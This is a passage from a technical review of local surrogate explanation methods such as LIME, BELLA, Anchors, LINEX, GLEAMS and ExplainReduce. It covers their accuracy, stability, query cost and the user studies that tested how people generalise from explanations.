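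Anwar and colleagues compared MASALA with LIME and with CHILLI, an adaptation of LIME that samples according to the training data near the explained input x. One black box was a gradient-boosted model that predicts the remaining life of turbofan engines (the PHM08 dataset). The other was a recurrent neural network that predicts air temperature at Heathrow (MIDAS). They measured the difference between f(x) and g(x) for 20 random test inputs. On the engine data, MASALA's average error was 35.9, compared with 60.5 to 67.2 for CHILLI and 67.0 to 70.8 for LIME, depending on the bandwidth. On the weather data, MASALA's error was 0.50, while LIME's ranged from almost zero at the two narrowest bandwidths to 4.66 at the widest.

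This measure doesn't show how large a region a surrogate covers, since a constant equal to f(x) would score a perfect zero. Narrow LIME's near-zero errors are therefore weak evidence in its favour, and its repeated explanations of the same weather record disagreed widely. MASALA's perfect consistency score is equally uninformative, because MASALA uses no random samples when it explains an input. The most useful finding is that the bandwidth with the lowest error for CHILLI on the engine data differed from one input to the next. Even methods that sample locally, such as S-LIME, leave the user to set the bandwidth.

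Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, enlarge the region for as long as the surrogate's accuracy justifies it. BELLA explains numerical predictions only. It sorts the dataset by distance from x, fits a sparse linear model to the nearest points, adds more points and fits again, until it has tried neighbourhoods up to the whole dataset. It judges each fit by

R = 1 − δ/μ,

where δ is the surrogate's mean squared error and μ is the error that would result from matching its predictions with f's outputs at random. BELLA keeps the neighbourhood for which the lower end of R's confidence interval is highest. More points narrow that interval, so a large neighbourhood beats a small one of similar accuracy.

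In one example, a neural network valued a telephone customer at 551 dollars. BELLA's surrogate gave about 557 dollars, and the explanation included the number of other customers it applied to, 476. The table gives averages over twelve datasets, with a neural network as the black box. "Share of data" is the share of the training data to which an explanation applied, and "robustness" is how similar an input's explanation is to those of its five nearest neighbours, where 1 means identical.

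| Method | Share of data | Normalised error | Robustness | Median seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.8% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 2.16 |
| SHAP | 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| MAPLE | 24.6% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| BELLA | 49.5% | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.60 |

The share of data counts the points used in the fit for BELLA, the points with any weight for MAPLE, and the points that fall in the listed bins for LIME. It does not measure how many points a surrogate predicts within a stated tolerance. A surrogate that served half the data would greatly weaken the objection that every region needs a new one, but these shares don't show that any does. The error column also concerns the explained input, as SHAP's zero error shows, because Shapley values add up to the prediction there by definition.

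A wide region can also meet BELLA's criterion even though the line fits badly there. For x² on [0, 4], the least-squares line has a slope of 4 where the true slope runs from 0 to 8, and its error reaches 2.67 at the ends. R is still 0.97, because it compares the error with the spread of f's outputs, which is large over a wide region. Two of the datasets suggest that this matters in practice. On data about the critical temperatures of superconductors, BELLA's surrogates applied to 53 per cent of the data with an error of 14.2, while MAPLE's applied to 4 per cent with an error of 1.05. On wind data, BELLA used the whole dataset for every input, so its surrogate was in effect global, and its error was 1.69 against MAPLE's 1.15. One surrogate is enough for that model if the user can accept the larger error.

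Radulovic and colleagues also ran BELLA on linear regressions, which a single surrogate could match exactly everywhere. On average, BELLA recovered 85 per cent of the five most important features. It probably missed the rest because it drops correlated features and shortens the feature list, so its explanation can be incomplete even when f is linear.

They warn that users may mistake a local explanation for a general correlation. The experiments cannot rule that out, because all their scores compare one function with another. A surrogate may match f on half the data even if its reader doesn't know which half, or can't use the surrogate to work out a prediction. Fidelity on sampled points is necessary for that kind of understanding but not sufficient.

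*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* describes an algorithm that looks for the largest box around x in which g stays within ε of f almost everywhere, so the reader knows where to rely on the surrogate. The box can be longer along some features than others. For f = x₁² + 5x₂ and a tolerance of 0.25, the tangent at (1, 1) is accurate for x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and for any x₂. A certified cube like that of Dhurandhar and colleagues has equal sides, so it could extend only half a unit from (1, 1) along each feature.

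The algorithm accepts a box as 99 per cent accurate, with 99 per cent confidence, if 459 random points inside it all pass the test. Finding the largest box is much harder than testing one. In the worst case, the number of evaluations grows as the number of ways to choose half the features, which is 252 for ten features, 184,756 for twenty and about 155 million for thirty. The algorithm avoids this by finding an interval for each feature separately and then merging features step by step, so the box it finds is large but may not be the largest. According to the paper, even the largest box covers only a tiny part of the input space at ten to thirty features.

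### Why close neighbours get different explanations

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested explanation methods on slightly altered images. As *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) reports, even minor changes could lead LIME to select substantially different features. The features can differ because f itself changes between the two inputs, because the two surrogates were fitted to different random samples, or because the region is badly chosen.

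The parabola x² shows how the real change in slope compares in size with sampling noise. Between x = 1 and x = 1.1 the true slope rises from 2 to 2.2. Suppose each surrogate is fitted to samples drawn uniformly from within one unit of its point. With 5,000 samples, the fitted slope at x = 1 varies by about 0.01 from run to run, so the difference between the two surrogates' slopes is nearly all real. With 50 samples it varies by about 0.09, and a user could easily see a difference of 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2. The noise also depends on f. If f were exactly linear and the regression had no penalty, every sample would give the same line.

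A user can separate the causes with a few extra runs. Rerunning the method on the same input with a new random seed reveals sampling noise, and changing the bandwidth shows whether the explanation depends on the region. Changing the feature slightly at both inputs and querying f shows whether the effect really differs. Some published definitions of stability combine these causes. *ABLE* (2025) counts an explanation as stable if it survives both a small change to the input and a new random seed. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures the two separately and calls agreement between similar inputs "regularity".

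*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) isolates the effect of region size on LIME's explanations. The researchers trained a random forest on artificial data with eight features, where different features mattered in different parts of the space. They ran LIME 100 times on one point from each part. It often selected features that did not matter locally, including the one that only determined which part a point was in. When they made the sampling region ten times narrower for one of the points, LIME found the locally important features much more often and stopped selecting the one that separated the parts. More samples from the original region would have made LIME's selections more consistent but would not have corrected them.

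In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), LIME gave very consistent explanations of a fault detector across repeated runs, but its explanations of a neural network that predicts energy use varied more for inputs near the boundary between building types. If f changes abruptly at such a boundary, a straight line fits badly there and its slope depends more on which samples fall on each side.

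Replacing the sampled fit with the exact gradient removes the sampling noise but can make the explanations of neighbouring points differ more. The function f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(40x) is a straight line with a ripple that never moves it by more than 0.05. Its first-order Taylor expansions at x = 0 and x = 0.079 have slopes of opposite sign, 3 and −1. Lines fitted to many samples within half a unit of each point both have slopes within 0.01 of 1. For the step from one point to the other, the fitted line correctly implies a rise of about 0.08, while the gradient at zero implies 0.24. The gradient is accurate for much smaller steps. The width of the sampling region can therefore be chosen to suit the size of change the user has in mind, whereas a Taylor expansion has no such setting.

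In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) aim to make the explanations of neighbouring inputs agree. It makes little sense, they argue, to advise one loan applicant to increase their salary and a nearly identical applicant to reduce theirs. Their method, LINEX, uses the neighbourhood that LIME or another method would use, rather than searching for a region. It draws two resamples from that neighbourhood and fits a surrogate that combines a linear model from each. The fitting is a game in which each model is adjusted, within a limit, to move the combined coefficient towards the best value for its own sample. Under the paper's assumptions, a feature's coefficient is zero if the two samples imply opposite signs, and the smaller of the two values if the signs agree.

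As part of the comparison, the researchers tested directly whether a surrogate can be reused for neighbouring inputs. They measured the average error of surrogates at their own inputs, then the error at those same inputs when using surrogates built for neighbouring inputs. MEPS is a survey of medical expenditure, and MeLIME is a LIME variant that generates realistic neighbours.

| Dataset | Method | Error at own input | Error using neighbours' surrogates |
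|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 |
| Iris flowers | LINEX | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| MEPS | LIME | 0.158 | 0.214 |
| MEPS | LINEX | 0.130 | 0.164 |
| Fashion images | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 |
| Fashion images | LINEX | 0.100 | 0.304 |

On the flower data, LIME's error grows almost ninefold when a surrogate is applied to a neighbouring input. On the medical data it grows by about a third, so refitting looks less necessary there, although the surrogates were less accurate to begin with. On the fashion images, MeLIME's surrogates are almost perfect at the explained input but not meaningfully better than LINEX's when applied to neighbours, which shows how misleading a score at the explained input can be.

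LINEX also reduced the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring flowers from 0.319 to 0.044. Averaging LIME's explanations over the same two resamples reduced it to 0.143. Averaging cannot change f, so much of the disagreement between LIME's explanations on these data seems to have come from sampling and fitting, though the averages have wide error margins. Over all datasets and measures, LINEX did better than its rivals in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5.

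LINEX's two resamples come from the same neighbourhood, so they differ only by chance and can agree even where the slope of f changes. If f rises with a slope of 3 on one side of x and falls with a slope of −1 on the other, two large resamples that each cover both sides will both give a slope of about 1, and LINEX will report a steady increase. If the slopes are 1 and −1, they cancel, and the user may see a zero for a feature that matters on both sides. In a trial at a financial institution, experts found LINEX's explanations sensible for 913 of 1,000 invoices, especially in their signs. This is encouraging for people who must act on the output, but it measures agreement with the experts' expectations, and a faithful explanation of a faulty model should contradict those expectations.

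### What refitting costs

At 5,000 samples per explanation, explaining 100,000 records takes 5 × 10⁸ queries to f, or nearly six days at a millisecond per query. Looking at ten radii, as advised, multiplies that total by up to ten. *Explainability Fact Sheets* noted in 2019 that LIME specifies no minimum sample size that would guarantee a stable explanation, so 5,000 may be more than some models need and too few for others.

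Batching reduces the running time but not the number of queries. If the hardware processes 1,000 queries in ten milliseconds, the six days shrink to about 83 minutes. A user who pays a tenth of a cent per query would still pay 500,000 dollars for 5 × 10⁸ queries. Dhurandhar and colleagues mention the per-query cost as a reason not to enlarge samples freely.

Sharing samples across records saves far more queries. LIME's default sample does not depend on the explained input, so a provider could query f on a single pool of 5,000 points and reweight the outputs for every record. However, few of those points would lie near any given record. A pool of a million points would still cut the number of queries by a factor of 500, but with ten features the nearest sample would be only about 40 per cent closer than in the smaller pool.

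BELLA and MAPLE need only f's prediction for each record in the dataset, or 100,000 queries in this case, and the rest of their computation is fitting the surrogates. At the median times that Radulovic and colleagues measured, 100,000 explanations would take LIME 60 hours, BELLA 44 hours and MAPLE about half an hour on one machine. BELLA's search becomes slow with many features. On the superconductor data, which have 81 features, it took 242 seconds per explanation, or two months for all 21,262 records.

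A certified cube lets the user skip some fits, but certifying it also takes queries. Suppose the algorithm tests ten candidate cubes with 1,000 queries each. Together with the 5,000 for fitting the surrogate, each region then needs 15,000 queries, so reuse saves queries only if the average region serves more than three records. That is plausible where many records are nearly alike but unlikely where records are sparse.

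A provider could also train a second model to predict the coefficients from the input. If it learned from 10,000 fitted surrogates, the other 90,000 records would need no new queries, which would cut the number of queries by 90 per cent. The predicted coefficients would only approximate those of the surrogates, which are themselves approximations, and the errors would probably be largest for unusual records, which are often the ones people want explained. A few direct queries could check the prediction for any record that matters. None of these methods reduces the number of coefficient lists a person would have to read, which remains 100,000. Methods such as ExplainReduce address that separate problem by picking a few surrogates to represent many.

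## Studies of people who apply a local explanation to new cases

A local surrogate describes a model only within a limited region, so whether it misleads readers depends on how they use it. A reader who applies its weights to another case may confidently predict the wrong output. Fidelity scores cannot detect this mistake, so researchers have asked people to predict a model's output on new cases.

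Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, show how a LIME explanation of one sentence can mislead a reader about another. Their two example sentences contain "not bad" and "not good". In the explanation of the first, "not" has a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to the second sentence would wrongly expect "not" to make the model's prediction more positive there too. Neither explanation indicates that its weights may not apply to the other sentence.

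### Rules that state their own conditions

Ribeiro and colleagues replace the weights with an if-then rule called an *anchor*. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts positive. Two quantities describe a rule:

- *Precision* is the share of sampled inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the explained input.
- *Coverage* is the share of all sampled inputs that satisfy the rule, whether or not the prediction is the same.

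Suppose 200 of 1,000 sampled loan applicants satisfy a rule, and the model gives 192 of them the same prediction as the explained applicant. The rule has 96 per cent precision and 20 per cent coverage. It counts as an anchor because Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 95 per cent precision.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each stage the algorithm samples inputs that satisfy the candidate rules, queries the model on them and keeps the ten most precise candidates. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass the threshold. Precision is estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

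A reader can check whether a new case meets the rule's conditions, but the rule gives no prediction for cases that don't. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts a bad loan whenever the applicant's FICO credit score is at most 649. A refused applicant learns that changing other details would rarely help while the score stays in that range, but not what the model would predict at a score of 660. A slope would at least give an estimate. Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, add that Anchors does not support models that predict a number, and that its precision requirement often leaves cases without a rule.

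Anchors also uses bins for numeric features, in conditions such as "28 < Age ≤ 37". The algorithm tests the prediction across the whole range, so the bin does not distort the rule as it can a Tabular LIME coefficient. But if the model's behaviour changes at 33, no rule built on these bins can end there. The Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations. Rules also become very narrow near a decision boundary. The anchor for one person, whom the model classed as high-income with a probability of only 0.57, needed nine conditions, including age, race, sex, education and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, although readers may still generalise it wrongly.

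### The Anchors user study

Before testing people, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a reader who applies every LIME explanation to every new case. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, this reader predicted the model's output correctly 66 to 81 per cent of the time. A simulated reader who applied anchors only where their conditions held was correct 93 to nearly 100 per cent of the time.

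A second simulated reader used a LIME explanation only when the surrogate's predicted probability was high enough. With the right cut-off, this reader matched the precision of anchors and covered more cases in five of the nine combinations. So LIME's weights often contain enough information to predict new cases. But the right cut-off ranged from 67 to 91 per cent, and finding it required the model's answers on the test cases, which a real reader doesn't have. A cut-off based on distance from the explained case worked less well.

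The human study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They predicted a model's output on new cases, first without an explanation, then after seeing one. The outputs were classifications of people's income, forecasts of reoffending, and answers to questions about two images. Each student used LIME for some tasks and anchors for others. They were to answer only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know". The last two columns of the table come from multiplying the reported averages, so they are approximate.

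| Task | Explanation | Answered | Correct when answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 80% | 55% | 44% | 36% |
| Income | LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% | 28% |
| Income | Anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| Reoffending | None | 64% | 83% | 53% | 11% |
| Reoffending | LIME | 55% | 98% | 54% | 1% |
| Reoffending | Anchor | 25% | 98% | 24% | 1% |
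| First image | None | 40% | 62% | 24% | 15% |
| First image | LIME | 72% | 58% | 41% | 30% |
| First image | Anchor | 32% | 93% | 30% | 2% |
| Second image | None | 31% | 68% | 21% | 10% |
| Second image | LIME | 54% | 76% | 41% | 13% |
| Second image | Anchor | 27% | 99% | 27% | 0% |

The clearest evidence of misplaced confidence comes from the first image, where students who had seen one LIME explanation answered far more questions but were slightly less accurate, so their wrong answers doubled. But on the income task, LIME reduced wrong answers. LIME users gave more right answers than anchor users on all four tasks, because anchor users declined to answer so often.

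The results changed again when students saw a second explanation for the income and reoffending tasks. On income, LIME users answered more questions than anchor users (79 against 62 per cent) and were slightly more accurate (90 against 87 per cent). On reoffending, LIME users' accuracy fell from 98 to 73 per cent. With about 13 students per method and ten questions per round, these changes may be partly due to chance.

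The study also doesn't show why anchors prevented errors. An anchor specifies where it applies, but it is also easier to use than a list of weights, and either could be the reason. Students given one anchor took between a third and two thirds as long per prediction as students given one LIME explanation. To isolate the effect of specifying where an explanation applies, a study would have to compare the same linear explanation with and without its region marked.

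### What happens when people must answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticise this design for allowing people to skip questions, which favours explanations that apply to few cases. They also point out that if a model is usually right, people can predict its output by guessing the true answer, without understanding the model. They therefore required an answer to every question and used equal numbers of cases that the model had got right and wrong.

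They tested 32 undergraduates on movie reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input and predicted what the model would do with an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations.

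On the tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (margin of error 8.8) from an average of 70.7 per cent. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant, but the margins of error are too wide to show that LIME was better than Anchors. On movie reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 1.0 point and Anchors by 1.7, and neither gain was significant.

These results conflict less with the earlier study than they seem to. Requiring an answer favours the explanation that helps people get more cases right, while making answers optional lets anchor users avoid errors. In one of Hase and Bansal's items, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet", which the altered review replaced with "teary". The rule no longer applied, so the careful response was "I don't know", but the test did not allow it. The LIME explanation did not help either, because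 its weights were too small to suggest that the changes would reverse the prediction, as they did.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. For tabular data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 percentage points. Users' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing how accurately they can predict the model's output.

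Later studies have mostly adapted these tests to other kinds of explanation. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) applies the Anchors set-up to images, asking people whether a model would give altered versions of an image the same label. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adapts Hase and Bansal's design to language models' explanations of their own answers. Neither study replicates the comparison between LIME and anchors.

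Researchers have also tried replacing human participants with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a software agent to predict a model's output. The agent did best with LIME, second best with Anchors and worst with no explanation, the same order as in people. With LIME, it scored 100 per cent after 1,000 training examples, but it received the explanation of the input whose output it had to predict, and a LIME explanation can reveal that output. Hase and Bansal kept explained and tested inputs separate to prevent this. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports a related problem with using language models in place of people, which is that the models may not use the explanations and may rely instead on prior information about the task. Such simulations can help researchers design a study, but they don't show whether a human reader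 notices where an explanation stops applying.

### Overrating one's understanding of the whole model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied how much people think they learn from a collection of local explanations, with 40 participants in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests and a random forest's predictions of default. Colours showed the Shapley value of each entry. Participants could also load other requests and try out invented ones. They first rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They then described how it worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results, and they rated their understanding again after each of these steps.

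By the end, 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the crowd workers had lowered their first rating. They had answered 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, where guessing would give 1.86. Chromik and colleagues call this an *illusion of explanatory depth*, a term from psychology for people's tendency to think they understand a complex system until they have to explain it or use their knowledge.

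The crowd workers overrated their understanding even before they saw any explanation, and the explanations added to the illusion. Their average rating was 4.33 before the explanations, 4.75 after them, and 3.64 after the test results. The study had no group that took the test without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved predictions.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked. Some found it hard to judge when to generalise from an unusual case. Some assumed that a feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction, and when they found exceptions, they judged the model illogical. The Shapley values did not support this first-order assumption. Because Shapley values have no stated region, the study is only indirect evidence about LIME.

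More recent work suggests that readers fill gaps in an explanation without noticing. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. They generally understood what an explanation showed, but when a question went beyond it, they often answered by inventing a plausible assumption. For example, some took the shape of one feature's curve as evidence of that feature's importance. Access to further explanations did not reliably correct them. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), some of the 16 students interviewed applied one prediction task's explanation to a different task.

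Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that identifies when a question is outside an explanation's scope, explains why, and offers another explanation that can answer it. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. This is good evidence that readers can learn an explanation's limits if they are told about them. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because the chatbot also supplied the missing information.

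### Whether ranges improve decisions

People can recognise a limit without making a better decision. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring decisions by asking 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, another saw feature importance scores, and a third saw a *point counterfactual*, a single set of changed feature values that would change the AI's prediction. The fourth saw an *interval counterfactual*, which gives ranges of such values.

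People who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Röber and colleagues describe the ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but they found no significant differences between the explanation types. When participants later had to predict the AI's output on new houses without help, no group did significantly better than the others. The ranges may have helped people use the prediction in front of them, but there is no sign that people learned from them how the AI would behave on other houses.

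The group that saw ranges also relied on the AI more often than the group without explanations. This was sensible because the AI tended to be more accurate than the participants, but the same trust in a worse model would do harm. The ranges describe changes that would alter a prediction, not the region in which a surrogate is accurate. None of the studies in this section tested whether marking that region leads to better decisions.

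### The medical defence of post-hoc explanations

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They are replying to critics who say that an approximation of a black box cannot give doctors real understanding. They note that doctors rely on colleagues' explanations, although these often don't match how the colleagues reached their judgments. They claim that post-hoc explanations can lead to more accurate decisions, better justification of decisions, and a *functional understanding* of the system, which includes predicting how its outputs respond to changes in the input.

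The first benefit does not require explanations that carry over to other patients. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions on X-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately with maps of the image areas that had influenced the AI than with the black-box system alone. The radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. A map of one X-ray can help with that X-ray, and the next patient gets a new map, so the need to refit adds computation but does not cause errors.

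Justification mostly concerns one patient too. A doctor defending a particular decision needs an explanation that is accurate for that case. To defend using the system at all, the doctor needs evidence about many patients. Hatherley and colleagues would take that evidence from information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses, so the local explanation does not have to supply it.

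The part of the defence that concerns functional understanding, however, does need explanations that carry over to new inputs. Hatherley and colleagues rely on a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its input. Like the loan applicant who asks about a higher income, a doctor who asks how lower blood pressure would change a patient's risk score needs an explanation that holds at the new value. A doctor who uses what they learned from one patient to predict the system's output for another needs the explanation to hold for the second patient as well.

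*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even incorrect ones. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage overreliance, but point out that human explanations also cause overconfidence. They suggest making doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's. But a doctor can ask a colleague whether the same reasoning would apply to an older patient, whereas a doctor given a list of weights would have to change the age in the record and run the model again.

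## Experiments that replace many local explanations with a few regional ones

A hospital that reruns an explanation method for every patient may be repeating work. If the model f behaves similarly for many patients, their surrogates should be nearly interchangeable, and one could serve the whole group. Methods that give many inputs one regional explanation therefore test the objection that local surrogates require a new model for every region. If a few explanations describe f about as well as one per input does, refitting for each input is wasteful and avoidable.

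### Early attempts

LIME summarises a whole model with *submodular pick*, which selects a few records whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. It doesn't check whether a selected surrogate predicts f anywhere else. Once one selected explanation includes temperature, another in which temperature has the opposite effect adds nothing to the coverage score for that feature.

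Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018), in *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, tested how varied such selections are. They chose four records from data on Boston house prices, either by submodular pick or at random, and measured how far each was from the nearest of the other three. The records chosen by submodular pick were less varied in their features than the random ones, with an average distance of 3.20 compared with 3.75, but their predicted prices were slightly more spread out.

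Their own method sorts the records by f's output, cuts the outputs into intervals, and can also divide each interval into clusters of similar inputs. It fits one linear model to each piece and places the cuts where they minimise the total error. On the Boston data, linear models fitted to four pieces had a mean squared error of 3.40 against the predictions of a random forest, compared with 16.79 for a single linear model and 21.17 for a decision tree with four leaves.

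This comparison makes the four pieces look better than they should. Their borders depend on f's output, so finding the right piece for a new house requires f's prediction, which already narrows down the answer. If outputs were spread evenly, cutting them into four equal intervals and always predicting the midpoint would explain 15/16 of the variance without using any features.

A piece defined by outputs can also combine inputs where f behaves in opposite ways. Ahuja and colleagues trained a forest on data from (x₁ + x₂)², which is high where x₁ + x₂ is either large and positive or large and negative. The output rises with x₁ in the first area and falls in the second, so no single slope is right for both. Four output intervals had an error of 0.54, while two intervals with two clusters each, also four pieces, had an error of 0.18.

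Britton's VINE instead groups records by how f responds to one feature. For each record, it varies that feature, keeps the others fixed and plots f's predictions as a curve. The average of these curves is a *partial dependence plot*, a common global explanation that can hide opposite effects. If f = x₁x₂ and x₂ is spread evenly around zero, the average curve for x₁ is flat, although each record's curve is a line with slope x₂. VINE clusters the curves and describes each cluster with a condition on the features, such as "x₂ is above 0".

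VINE also partly answers the second objection, because it shows the user a curve instead of a single slope. For 1,000 records, ten features and 20 points per curve, it needs 200,000 queries to f, compared with 5 million for 1,000 LIME explanations. But it groups the records separately for each feature, so understanding one prediction can mean combining ten groupings. Some points on the curves are also unrealistic. In Britton's example of health records, VINE would query f about children who are six feet tall.

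### GLEAMS: one linear model per box

Visani and colleagues designed GLEAMS to do all its querying before anyone asks for an explanation. It spreads N points evenly through the input space, using a standard sequence that leaves few gaps, and queries f at each point. It then fits a linear model to all the results. If the fit isn't good enough, it splits the space in two along one feature and repeats the process in each part.

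To choose a cut, GLEAMS sorts the points in a box by one feature and goes through them in order. It keeps running totals of the linear model's errors, and of each error multiplied by each feature's value:

B(t) = (1/√n) · Σ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ) xᵢ / σ², summed over the first nt points.

Here n is the number of points in the box, yᵢ is f's output at point i, β holds the fitted coefficients, σ² is the average squared error, and xᵢ includes a leading 1 for the intercept. The totals stay close to zero if one linear model fits the whole box, but drift away from zero and then return if the right coefficients change partway along. GLEAMS cuts the box at the feature and position where the combined size of the totals is largest.

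For f = x₁x₂ on a box centred on zero, this rule correctly cuts at zero, whereas MASALA's one-feature plots give no basis for a cut. But the rule can miss the right place, as it does for |x| between −1 and 1. Two lines that meet at 0 are enough to fit this function, but the totals are largest at −0.5 and 0.5, so the first cut misses the bend and GLEAMS has to make more cuts than the function requires.

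GLEAMS stops cutting a box when the linear model reproduces at least 95 per cent of the variation in f's outputs there, or when too few points remain. Because this threshold is relative to the variation within the box, GLEAMS can make more boxes than it needs. For example, a line fitted to x² between 0 and a reproduces 93.75 per cent of the variation whatever the value of a, so GLEAMS keeps cutting the box next to zero until too few points remain, even when the errors are tiny.

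Once the boxes exist, producing an explanation takes almost no time, because the program only has to find the box that contains the input and read off its coefficients. The user can see the box's borders, which LIME does not provide, and can move a slider to follow the prediction through neighbouring boxes as one feature changes. GLEAMS also calculates each feature's global importance by averaging its absolute coefficients across the boxes, weighted by volume. A large empty box can therefore count for more than a small one that contains most of the data.

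The paper gives N as 15, but 15 points would be too few for even one cut on its datasets. The 15 is probably an exponent, since sequences of this kind usually have a length that is a power of two. N would then be 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and GLEAMS would need about as many queries as seven LIME explanations.

Visani and colleagues tested GLEAMS on wine, house-sale and Parkinson's disease data, with a gradient-boosted model (XGBoost) and a neural network as black boxes. *Local monotonicity* is the rank correlation between the size of each feature's coefficient and how much f's output varies as that feature changes within the GLEAMS box. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree. *Recall* is the share of features used by a restricted model that appear among the explanation's top features.

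| Dataset | Black box | Local monotonicity, LIME | Local monotonicity, GLEAMS | Recall, LIME | Recall, GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | XGBoost | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Wine | Neural network | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| House sales | XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| House sales | Neural network | 0.63 | −0.19 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Parkinson's | XGBoost | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
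| Parkinson's | Neural network | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

GLEAMS ranked features better than LIME for all three XGBoost models, but its rankings were useless for two of the three neural networks. Visani and colleagues attribute the poor rankings to the larger number of features in those datasets, and expect that using more points would help. They describe GLEAMS's recall as comparable with LIME's, which is fair for the wine dataset but not where recall falls from 0.86 with LIME to 0.50 with GLEAMS. Rankings based on partial dependence, a global method, had higher local monotonicity than GLEAMS's in five of the six comparisons.

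These results are an inconclusive test of the first objection. They don't include the number of boxes, so a reader can't tell whether GLEAMS replaced thousands of surrogates with ten or with several hundred. Neither measure shows how closely the boxes' linear models match f. GLEAMS succeeded most clearly on artificial functions that were linear within rectangles, reproducing them almost exactly.

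### ExplainReduce: choosing a few surrogates from many

In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) use existing methods to fit local surrogates, then look for those that also work well on other inputs. They had noticed in earlier work that most records could be explained by a neighbour's surrogate with almost no loss of accuracy, so many surrogates in a large collection must be redundant.

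Their procedure starts with m surrogates, g₁ to g_m, from LIME or another method. It applies every surrogate to every one of n records and measures the loss ℓ between the surrogate's output and f's. For a chosen set S of surrogates and a tolerance ε, the coverage is

C(S, ε) = (number of records j for which the smallest ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)), over i in S, is at most ε) / n.

A record counts as covered if at least one surrogate in S comes close enough to f's output on that record. The aim is to find the k surrogates that together have the highest coverage. Checking every set soon becomes impractical, since there are about 255 billion ways to choose 5 surrogates from 500. ExplainReduce therefore uses a *greedy* algorithm, which repeatedly adds the surrogate that covers the most records not yet covered.

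For example, if f(x) = x² and there are seven records, at 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, the candidates are the tangents at those seven points. The tangent at a has an error of (x − a)², so with an error tolerance of 1 it covers every record within one unit of a.

| Tangent at | Records covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 5 |
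| 2.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2.5, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 2 |

The greedy algorithm first takes the tangent at 2, which covers five of the seven records and leaves out those at 0 and 4. No other tangent covers both, so the second choice adds only one record, for a total of six. The tangents at 1 and 3 together would have covered all seven, but the greedy algorithm misses that pair because neither tangent covers the most records on its own.

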